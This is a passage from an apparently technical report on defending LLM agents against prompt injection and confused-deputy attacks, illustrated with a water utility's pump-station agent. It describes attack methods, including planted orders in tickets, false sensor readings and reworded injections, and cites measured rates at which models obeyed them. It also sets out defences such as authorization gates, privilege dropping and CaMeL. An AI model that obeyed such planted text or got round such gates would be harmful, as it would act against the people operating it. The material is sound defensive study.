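- With false obstacles in every direction, it stopped.
- With only the front clear, it also stopped, although it could have driven forward.

The robot did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. In the first two cases, though, the model responded sensibly to its input, and a conventional controller would probably have turned or stopped too. Burbano and colleagues note that researchers had already used false laser measurements against autonomous vehicles without language models. The model's decision seems questionable only in the third case, where stopping was at least cautious.

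Dorzhiev interprets the result to mean that the model did not check the measurements against other evidence. But as with the two identical reports about the gurgling pump, the model received no second source that contradicted the false one. The experiment also used no live sensor data. The result doesn't show what a model would do if, say, a camera image disagreed with the laser scanner.

It is also doubtful that the robot was a confused deputy. MITRE's narrower test requires that the attacker be unable to reach the target directly. Dorzhiev's attacker could send messages on the robot's internal network and, as Dorzhiev acknowledges, could have sent commands straight to the motors. Sending false measurements instead made the attack harder to detect, because the robot's records would show an obstacle and a reasonable response to it. A monitor that trusted the model's decisions would not have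 flagged anything. Authenticating messages on the internal network would stop this attack.

Authentication wouldn't help if the attacker changed what a sensor measures. Someone who lifts the float of a level sensor at Station 4 makes a genuine device send a false reading over a secure connection. That person has no access to the pump controls, so the agent would be a confused deputy in the full sense if it started or stopped a pump as a result. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) treats any channel that supplies data to the model as a possible route for attack. This is a prudent assumption for a designer, but it doesn't show how often language-model agents would act on a false reading.

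To test how well an agent handles falsified readings, researchers would need to give it several sensors, let an attacker falsify one, and compare its decisions with those of a conventional controller and a human operator. A pump station would suit this test because a false level reading should disagree with the pump's electric current and the flow in the outgoing pipe. An agent that noticed the disagreement could be safer than a simple controller that relies on the level sensor alone. No published experiment seems to have run such a test on an agent that controls industrial equipment.

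## Training and filtering models to ignore planted instructions

A false level reading contains no instruction for a model to refuse. Most of the documented attacks, however, used planted text, and developers have made models much better at ignoring it. The main methods David C lists are training a model to prioritise its real instructions, marking untrusted text, and screening inputs with a detector. Companies can use all three together.

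### Ranking instructions by source

A developer can train a model on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. For instance, an operator might ask for a summary of several tickets, one of which contains an instruction to change a setpoint. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring that instruction. Over many examples, the model should learn to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any instructions in a ticket or web page.

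OpenAI tests this ranking against indirect injection and against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. If the utility's standing instructions prohibited contractors from changing setpoints, the repair contractor's request would be a direct attack, while an order in the public ticket would be indirect injection.

People can't write enough attacks by hand for this training, so OpenAI generates them with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI also trains the model to keep completing legitimate tasks, so that it doesn't learn to ignore all outside text.

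The method assumes that the model can tell who wrote each piece of text, but Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh role tags gives reason to doubt this. It also assumes that training against known attacks will help against new ones. Even if both assumptions hold, the method only teaches the model to rank instructions, so it doesn't address the invented report of a gurgling pump, which contains no instructions.

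### Marking untrusted text

The software around the model does the marking. In the simplest version, it puts each ticket between a pair of tags and tells the model that everything between them is data. A ticket's writer could defeat this by including a closing tag, so that the rest of the ticket seemed to be outside the marked area. The software can prevent this by removing tags from tickets or by adding an unguessable random code to its own tags.

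David C notes that Microsoft found several ways to mark data that make injection harder, and that even ordinary XML tags can help. ASIDE applies the same idea more thoroughly by rotating the embeddings of data.

Marking works only if the software can identify which text is untrusted. This is easy for a public ticket but harder for an operator's note that quotes a resident's email. In the GhostJacking attack, the planted text reached Cursor inside an analysis by Sentry's own agent, so a mark based on the immediate sender would have been wrong. Even when the mark is correct, the model may give it too little weight.

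### Screening with a detector

A detector is a separate program that blocks or flags inputs that look malicious. It is often a small language model trained on examples of attacks. Some developers also use probes, which look for signs of an attack in the main model's internal activity.

Detectors rely on attacks differing from legitimate text in ways they have learned to recognise. Commercial detectors missed nearly all the text planted in logs, where the attacks resembled ordinary records. David C particularly warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

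False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose the utility receives 10,000 tickets a year, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the utility discards everything flagged, it will stop 9 attacks but lose about 100 honest reports. It could instead have a person read the flagged tickets, which is manageable at about two a week.

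Combining a detector with a well-trained model helps most when they fail on different texts. If the detector misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 1%, only 0.1% get past both, provided their failures are independent. An attacker will look for text that gets past both, such as a plausible maintenance note, so the real rate could be close to 1%.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

In a static test, researchers run a fixed set of attacks against a model. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence or sees how it responds, and changes the attack accordingly. A defence can do very well on a static test and badly on an adaptive one.

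*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety training), using attacks tailored to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

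Simply rewording a planted instruction can greatly change how often a model follows it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, compared a crude injection with one that presented the same dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The share of trials in which the model attempted the action rose from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 0% to 57.1% for a small Gemma model. Each comparison used between 46 and 74 cases. A developer who had tested Gemma only with the crude version would have concluded that it was immune. In Spanish tests of Latam-GPT, however, the new wording lowered the rate from 24% to 4%.

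### How well recent models resist

Models released since then are much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, in automated attacks based on GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over individual attempts, compared with the earlier figure of 96.23%. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

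Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that Sol, a model in the same family as Astra, matched Astra's 99.99% on direct attacks but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. Sol therefore failed almost 14 times as often as Astra on indirect attacks, which matter most for an agent that reads outsiders' tickets.

OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so these attacks may resemble those the model saw in training. A test with the security company Gray Swan partly avoids this problem because its attacks come from public competitions, such as the one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, so the work is not entirely independent of the developers.

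The Gray Swan test used 1,810 attacks from early 2026 that try to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. With its safeguards on, Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts at a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, Astra's chance of failing each one would be about 0.6%, almost three times its failure rate against OpenAI's own attacks. The test was static because the contestants had written their attacks months before Astra's release, and an attacker who could adapt to Astra might do better.

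Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an even lower attack success rate on a Gray Swan test, at 2.0% after 15 attempts compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This doesn't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Astra, because the two companies may have used different selections of attacks. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, the 95% confidence limit, and it may be higher because real attackers don't choose attacks at random.

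Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in a test of adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is very hard to attack.

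An agent's task can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. A utility therefore can't assume a model's coding score will apply to an agent that reads tickets and changes setpoints.

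OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so these figures may already be out of date. They still show that the results of *The Attacker Moves Second* don't apply to every later model. But a leading model might still fail under a long attack by someone who had studied its particular deployment. Tenet's tailored attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite that model's perfect score on Shah's log benchmark.

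### Cheaper models and flagships

Many companies use cheaper models for high-volume work such as sorting tickets, and these models may be easier to attack. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the task. On average, the attacks succeeded 60.3% of the time against 12 cheaper models and 18.9% of the time against 15 flagships.

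In these figures, an attack counted as successful if the model issued the unauthorized tool call or produced a secret marker value that the test had planted. The tools were in a sandbox, so no money moved and no real secret leaked. In a real deployment, other software might have blocked some of the calls.

The comparison between the two groups is weak. Mellafe Zuvic assigned models to the groups by judging their price and suitability for high-volume work, and gives no confidence interval for the difference. Both groups include models with high rates, and with only 15 flagships, one model that always fails adds almost 0.07 to the flagship mean. The comparison also doesn't separate price from age. GPT-4o-mini, which attempted the unauthorized action every time, dates from 2024, so its result may reflect older training as much as low price.

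Comparing models within one generation avoids part of this problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the action in 98% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. This is only one pair, but together with the gap between GPT-6 Sol and Astra, it is a good reason to test the exact model an agent will use. A company that approves an agent after testing it with a flagship model and then switches to a cheaper one will need to test it again.

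### Many attempts at a low success rate

Suppose each planted text has a probability $p$ of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this gives 63%. At Astra's 0.21%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance of success. To keep the attacker's chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the model could fail at most about once in 100,000 attempts.

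An automated attacker can make 1,000 attempts, so the formula is a warning against treating 99.9% as safe. But real attempts aren't independent, and results for Anthropic's older models show how far off the formula can be because of this. The table compares the formula with results for Opus 4.5 (from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and for Opus 4.6 operating a computer without extra safeguards (from VentureBeat).

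| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.99% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts mostly go into situations where the model is strong. If $p_i$ is the success rate in situation $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average, then

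$$\text{average of } \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^N.$$

In an extreme case, one deployment in a thousand might fail every time and the rest might never fail. The average failure rate would be 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts against a randomly chosen deployment would succeed would also be only 0.1%. The utility can take only limited comfort from this because it doesn't know whether its own deployment is the weak one.

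The formula can also give too low a figure because it assumes that $p$ stays the same, whereas an adaptive attacker improves with each attempt. If the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the model, the utility may see only one ticket, and the 0.1% average would be almost useless for estimating that ticket's chance of success.

Defenders can reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their text and failed calls may reveal them early. If the utility could block an attacker after five attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance would be about 1%. Blocking is hard with an anonymous web form, because each ticket can carry a new name. A model that ignores a planted order also produces no failed call, so the utility would need to record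 suspicious tickets even when nothing happens.

### Whether a low rate is enough

Some developers consider the remaining risk very small. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" for Opus 5 when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes and Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code. On this view, a company should judge an agent like any other imperfect system, by comparing its benefits with its expected losses.

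That is a reasonable way to judge many agents. Most tickets come from honest people, so the failure rate per ticket will be far lower than the rate per attack. Waiting for a perfect model could mean giving up large benefits indefinitely.

The result depends heavily on what a successful attack can do, though. Suppose the pump-station agent saves the utility $200,000 a year, and an attacker submits 100 planted tickets that each have a 0.21% chance of working, for an expected 0.21 successes. If each success costs $20,000, the expected loss is $4,200 and the agent is clearly worth having. If each can cause $5 million in damage, the expected loss is $1.05 million and the utility should not run the agent in this form, even though the model is equally resistant in both cases.

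Those who want a guarantee outside the model also object to relying on the 0.21% figure, because it comes from a test and an attacker can choose a text, a deployment and a moment for which the true rate is much higher. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. That means assuming a 100% success rate and asking whether the utility could tolerate the result. Mellafe Zuvic similarly assumes that some injections will work and concentrates on what the surrounding software does with the tool call.

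David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection, in which developers built many vulnerable websites before a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. The Decoder notes that the company admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes its later Lockdown Mode, which can limit risky features such as web browsing or disable them so that even persuasive planted text can't turn them back on.

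The case for outside limits is stronger for physical equipment, because restoring a backup can't undo a burnt-out motor or a sewage overflow. A fixed limit on setpoints would hold even against an attacker who fully controlled the agent, if the controllers enforced it and the agent had no permission to change it. The attacker could still waste electricity or wear out a pump by choosing bad setpoints within the limit. A model that better resisted planted instructions would make that rarer, and the utility could tolerate the remaining failures.

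## Checking whose authority each action uses

A fixed limit on setpoints would stop an extreme value, but it applies to everyone equally, so the repair contractor could still get the agent to make an ordinary change that the contractor has no right to make. Hardy's remedy was to make each request rely on the authority of whoever was behind it. An agent needs to do the same for every tool call, because the people and tasks it serves have different rights.

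### Access to a tool and permission for a call

Developers usually restrict an agent by choosing which tools to list for the model. If the list contains no setpoint tool, the model can't call one. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", a confusing name because a capability in Hardy's sense names one object and permits its use. But a setpoint tool on the model's list lets the agent change any station's setpoint to any level, no matter who asked for the change.

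Per-call authorization is stricter. Before each tool call runs, software outside the model checks whether the current principal and task permit that call with those values. Checking the format is not enough. Software often confirms that a station number is a whole number, but that check would also accept the number of the wrong station.

Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* describes a mock medical assistant that the security company built to demonstrate the difference. The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, and had a tool that looked up a patient's history by patient number. A tester logged in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history and got it. Quarkslab then told the model to access only the logged-in patient's records. This stopped the direct request, but instructions hidden in a web file still made the model fetch patient 2's history.

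The repair that worked was a check in the tool that compared the requested patient number with the user recorded in the website's login session. With this check, the attack failed even with the original weak instructions. Quarkslab also suggests a shorter version in which the tool takes no patient number and always uses the logged-in user's. This is close to Hardy's remedy because the model no longer picks the target.

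### What agent frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely used products to see whether they make such a check. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payments company Stripe. None of them, by default, compares the values in a tool call with a policy and refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow them:

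- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check the format of the values, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these have no automatic power to stop it.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's values.
- Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the available actions and the rights of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

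To confirm the result, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call to simulate the output of a compromised model. LangChain executed the call through its normal procedure, changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a mock payment system. A similar test succeeded with LlamaIndex.

The audit covers the default behaviour of particular versions, not any checks that Stripe makes on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the results vulnerabilities, since the frameworks leave authorization to the developer. *Delegation Without Trust* reports much the same for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It finds that MCP does somewhat better because its rules tie each access token to one server, but they provide no way to narrow an agent's authority when it passes work to another agent. Both people who wrote that analysis work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but their agreement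 with a separate audit makes the finding more credible.

### A gate between the model and its tools

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software that receives each tool call and either allows or denies it. No language model takes part in the decision. The company running the agent writes a policy in advance, and the gate applies it in five steps:

1. **Scope.** The gate looks for the tool in the policy and denies the call if the tool isn't there.
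2. **Authorization.** It compares restricted values with lists of permitted ones. A payout account, for example, must be on the list of verified accounts.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the call moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key that identifies the request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Trusted software supplies this key.
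5. **Default deny.** The gate allows only calls that have passed every check, and treats any error as a denial.

When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same payout call through ScopeGate, the gate denied it at the second step. The next test made 48 fixed attempts to get past the checks with lookalike letters, invisible characters, wrong data types and strange amounts. None succeeded against the current version, but they had exposed a bug in an earlier one. Computers represent undefined results with a special value, "not a number", and any size comparison with it is false. The earlier version checked whether the amount was above the maximum, so it let a payment with this value through. The current version checks whether the amount is within the permitted range, so it denies the call.

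In an adaptive test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and the gate denied them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that the gate allowed.

These zeros measure how often an attack got past ScopeGate, not how often it fooled the model. In another test, Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked all ten. ScopeGate checks whether the account is on the verified list, so rewording the planted text can't improve the attacker's chances at that step. The bypass tests mainly look for programming errors, and 40 rounds with one attacker is a short search.

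ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. With so few trials, the true share of legitimate calls it blocks could be as high as 26%. In a real company, that share would depend mostly on how well the policy was written.

### Two calls at Station 4

The gate's published procedure does not look up who the user is, so the water utility would have to load a different policy for each person and task. Suppose the duty operator logs in and asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets for Station 4. The policy for this task permits setpoint changes only at Station 4, and only to levels between 1.2 and 1.8 metres. This range check replaces the money ceiling. The contractor's policy doesn't include the setpoint tool, so the gate would deny any setpoint change the contractor requested.

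One of the morning's tickets contains a planted order to raise the setpoint at Station 7 to 1.7 metres. The agent obeys and produces the call. The policy allows the tool and the level is within range, but Station 7 is not on the list, so the gate denies the call. The call never reaches the controller at Station 7, even though the attacker fooled the model.

Another ticket contains the invented report of a gurgling pump. The agent concludes that the pump is drawing in air and raises Station 4's setpoint from 1.3 to 1.8 metres. The gate allows the call because the operator has the right to make the change and the task covers the station. The operator would also want the higher level if the report were true. The well now has less spare room if the pump fails during a storm, as the attacker intended. Per-call authorization limits the attacker to actions the operator could have taken, and reducing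 the harm from those actions requires other measures.

### Why the policy must not come from the model

The gate works because the ticket can change the model's call but not the list that the gate checks that call against. If the agent could add stations to the list, the planted order for Station 7 could make it add Station 7 and then change the setpoint, and the gate would pass both calls.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore prohibits taking any part of the policy from a model's output, even indirectly. For example, an agent that compiles the list of verified suppliers from old emails might include an attacker's account months before anyone asks for a payment. The same risk arises if the software refreshes the policy from a shared document that the agent can edit. The policy must also stay the same throughout a conversation, so that nothing can change it between the approval and the action.

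The drawback of a strict ban is that someone must translate "deal with the morning's tickets" into stations and levels. If a model can't do this, the utility has to prepare templates for every kind of task or make operators fill in the limits themselves. Semgrep proposes a more flexible arrangement, which appears to be untested. Before starting work, the agent asks for limited access, such as permission to read one folder of quarterly reports for five minutes. The server grants only what the request and its own policy both permit.

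A model that had seen only the operator's request could draft such limits without a ticket's influence, so planted text alone doesn't justify a complete ban. But Mellafe Zuvic also wants the gate to hold against a model that someone tampered with before the utility installed it, and such a model could write a bad policy without reading any ticket. A reasonable compromise is to let a model suggest limits within a maximum that people have set. A bad suggestion could then block useful work, but it couldn't give the agent more authority than the utility had approved.

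### Dropping privileges to match what the agent has read

A different approach changes the agent's authority as text enters its context. The UK's NCSC advises that a language model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025), of the security company NCC Group, similarly recommends trusting a model only as much as its least trusted input. Brauchler describes agents that lose tools as less trusted text arrives. One example agent has tools to reboot a server, buy a product and summarise a profile, and software outside the model controls which remain available.

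If $A_i$ is the set of actions that the writer of text $i$ may take, a strict version of the rule gives the agent the authority

$$A_{\text{agent}} = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n,$$

which contains only the actions that every writer could have taken. When the contractor asks for a new setpoint, the contractor's own lack of authority removes the setpoint tool. When the operator asks the agent to deal with the tickets, the agent starts with the operator's rights and loses most of them on reading the first ticket from the public website.

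Members of the public can only submit fault reports, so after reading one of their tickets, the agent could do little else. It couldn't change a setpoint, start a pump, or even read the level sensor to check whether the ticket was true. Reading the vendor's manual would likewise stop the agent from configuring the pump as the operator had asked, because the manual's writers have no accounts at the utility.

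The rule stops the invented report of a gurgling pump, which passes the gate and most detectors. The agent has no authority over the setpoint after reading the report, so nobody has to decide whether the report is true. Any recommendation the agent made to the operator would carry about as much weight as a resident's complaint.

Brauchler's own wording is less strict. A model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or write "sensitive resources", and a utility could decide that a level reading is not sensitive. The agent could then investigate a public ticket and report its findings, but still couldn't make the repair. To let tickets lead to repairs without a person's involvement, the utility needs an exception to the rule or a design that separates the part of the system that reads the ticket from the part that acts.

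The software also has to track where text came from. If the agent saves a summary of the ticket to its long-term memory and reads it during a later task, the restriction should apply again. The GhostJacking attack on Sentry showed that checking only the immediate sender is not enough.

### How authority grows in a chain of agents

In the invoice case that Surapani and colleagues describe, an emailed request led to a payment. The user had allowed the main agent only to read invoices, and the email's writer had no authority over the user's money. The task's authority should have stayed the same or shrunk at each handover, but it grew when the main agent left out the read-only limit and the finance agent used its own standing right to make payments.

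With a list of approved accounts, the payment service would have stopped a payment to a stranger, but not an early or duplicate payment to a real supplier. If the request had included the read-only restriction, the service could have refused all of these payments.

Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is harder to bypass but often can use only the caller's credential. At the utility, a check in the software around the agent can take into account that the task concerns Station 4, but if the agent can also run commands on the utility's network, it might reach a controller without passing through that software. The utility could make the controllers refuse any call without the gate's approval, or check at both places.

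*Delegation Without Trust* tests a way to carry the limits along when one agent passes work to another. At each handoff, a central program called a broker issues a new short-lived token that works only for the receiving agent and never permits more than the previous token. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the simulation when the agents shared one broad credential. The size of that gap reflects the size of the simulated company, so the more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on the company's size. The protection fails if an attacker can impersonate the agent that holds the token.

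### Credentials tied to a purpose

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, develop the same idea in more detail. Their system records each agent's authority as a grant,

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle,$$

where $h$ is the agent that holds it, $p$ is the purpose, $L$ is the kinds of data the agent may move, $O$ is the operations it may perform, $S$ is the destinations it may use, $d$ is how many more times it may pass authority on, and $r$ records whether someone has cancelled the grant. Software outside the model checks every action against these limits. When an agent gives another agent a grant, the new one must stay within the old one on purpose, data, operations and destinations, and must have a lower $d$.

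For example, an agent summarising a confidential contract might ask a second agent to format the summary. The second agent receives a grant that lets it send text only to the user. If a clause planted in the contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside web address, the software denies the action. The software also denies any attempt to create a third agent with access to that address. If the user cancels the task, every grant descended from that task stops working, even for an agent that was waiting in a queue and starts after the cancellation.

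These grants, which Tran-Truong and colleagues call capabilities, don't quite fit Hardy's definition. One grant can cover several destinations, and the agent names the destination separately, so the grant only partly combines designation with authority.

In one test, two small open models read planted instructions in 45 simulated tasks each. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's action 42 times and Llama-3.2-3B 44 times, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct version of the software would have blocked them all, because each attempt broke a written limit.

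In a harder test, agents could converse over several turns and try again after a denial. Without protection, confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard, it leaked in nine, and the agents still completed all 45 runs without an attack. All nine leaks came from code review, one of five kinds of task in the test, and every attacked code review run leaked. The reviewing agent had permission to post comments where outsiders could read them, so it could put a secret in a comment without exceeding its permissions.

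Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their proof covers any check based on who is acting, for what purpose, with which kinds of data and to which destination, but not on the content or length of the message. If such a check permits a harmless message to a place the attacker can read, it must also permit a secret sent under the same description, because it cannot distinguish the two. In a related test, a monitor that inspected content stopped all the leaks, but the agents then completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks.

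In that test, a simple list of approved destinations did as well as DelegateGuard at preventing leaks overall. DelegateGuard's advantage was in cases the list couldn't express, such as an agent acting after a cancellation or sending the wrong data to an approved destination. It blocked all ten such actions, which the list allowed.

The results also depend on the original grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the software was enforcing its rules correctly. The software blocked all legitimate work when they left out an operation that the tasks needed.

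### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

The argument for capabilities proper is that they make some of these mistakes impossible to express. Miller and colleagues call the link between naming an object and having the right to use it "no designation without authority". They conclude that one common type of confused deputy problem, in which an attacker designates an object they may not access, "simply cannot occur" with this property.

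They also point out that access lists usually name accounts, while capability systems can give separate rights to each running copy of a program. The utility would give the agent new rights for each task instead of one account that can change every setpoint. The operator could also make access temporary by giving the agent a capability for a small forwarding program that passes commands to the pump controller, then later telling the forwarder to stop. This would also cut off any other agent that had received access through the forwarder.

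In 2016, Rajani and colleagues set out to determine exactly which attacks capabilities prevent. They defined a confused deputy attack for a small programming language in which privileged code runs alongside an attacker's code. A program is free of such attacks if, for every object the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The object ends up with the same content whatever the attacker does.
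- The attacker could have written that final content to the object directly, without the deputy.

The definition covers unauthorized changes but not leaks of information. Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker has to give the deputy a reference to the target, as in the attack on Tymshare's compiler.

Capabilities don't stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one of Rajani and colleagues' examples, privileged code reads a value from a place the attacker can write to and copies it into a protected object, much as a web server might pass a visitor's input to a database. In another, the attacker controls a yes-or-no setting that determines which of two fixed values the deputy writes. The attacker supplies no reference in either example, so the attacker's lack of a capability doesn't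 block the attack.

An agent with a capability only for Station 4's setpoint can't change Station 7, however persuasive the ticket. But the ticket can still influence whether the agent raises Station 4's setpoint and by how much, the two kinds of influence in Rajani and colleagues' examples. Surapani and colleagues write that a strict capability system leaves no way for the confused deputy to arise. Rajani and colleagues' examples contradict this, at least under their own definition, but they don't contradict Miller and colleagues' narrower claim about attackers who designate the target.

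Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the privileged code nor the computer's initial memory contains a reference to any object that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. The guarantee holds because the deputy then has no authority worth misusing. The utility's agent could meet these conditions only if it had no authority over setpoints. Rajani and colleagues say the restrictions make their language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

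They also prove that a different method stops all such attacks in their language without these restrictions. The system records every source that has influenced a value or a decision, and blocks a change to a protected object if any of those sources lacks authority over the object. This is a formal method similar to the privilege-dropping rule, and it has a similar drawback because it also blocks harmless programs.

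To avoid blocking wanted behaviour, their definition lets the programmer exempt code that is meant to respond to an outsider. Tymshare's customers, for instance, legitimately affected their own bills by submitting longer programs. If the utility wanted public tickets to affect setpoints, it would need such an exemption for them, and the proof would then not protect against a false ticket.

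## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

The strict rule for dropping privileges takes authority away from the whole agent as soon as it reads a stranger's ticket. Privilege separation is less drastic. It divides a system into parts with different authority, so that the part exposed to attackers has little. At the water utility, the part of the agent that reads tickets could be unable to change anything, and a separate part that never sees them could change setpoints.

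### Combinations to avoid

The simplest version of this idea lists things that no single model should have at once. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed that a model exposed to untrusted content should not be able to take any action an attacker could abuse. If private data might be mixed with that content, the model should also produce no outgoing links or images and call only outside services that won't leak the data.

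Willison later called the three conditions behind the support-ticket thefts the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" also limits which risky properties an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes the rule as partly inspired by the trifecta.

The mock-pump experiments showed that an attacker who only wants to change a setting doesn't need all three. The stricter 2023 rule forbids the current pump-station agent because it reads public tickets and can change setpoints. Willison acknowledged that the rules seemed to exclude most of the assistants people wanted and suggested using two models to get around this.

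### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it in a variable named VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
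2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

An instruction hidden in the email may spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that could act on it. The privileged model may directly see only answers chosen from a fixed list, such as "complaint" or "invoice". The controller first checks that each answer is on the list, so the answer cannot contain a new instruction.

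Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo it. It also can't help a user who unwittingly pastes an attacker's text into the request.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies another gap in the design. Willison explains its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so anyone who can edit the notes can substitute their own. The privileged model then chooses the right tool but sends the document to the attacker. As at Tymshare, the deputy uses its own authority on a target the attacker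 chose.

Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model receives the trusted request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls. The results don't go back to the privileged model.
3. Where the program needs something from a text, such as an address, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format.
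4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In Bob's case, the policy could allow email to addresses from a trusted source and have the system ask the user about any others. The fifth step is per-call authorization that also checks where a value came from. ScopeGate compares a payment account with a verified list, while CaMeL's policy can also check whether the account number came from a stranger's email. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, but the labels only describe values, so they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense.

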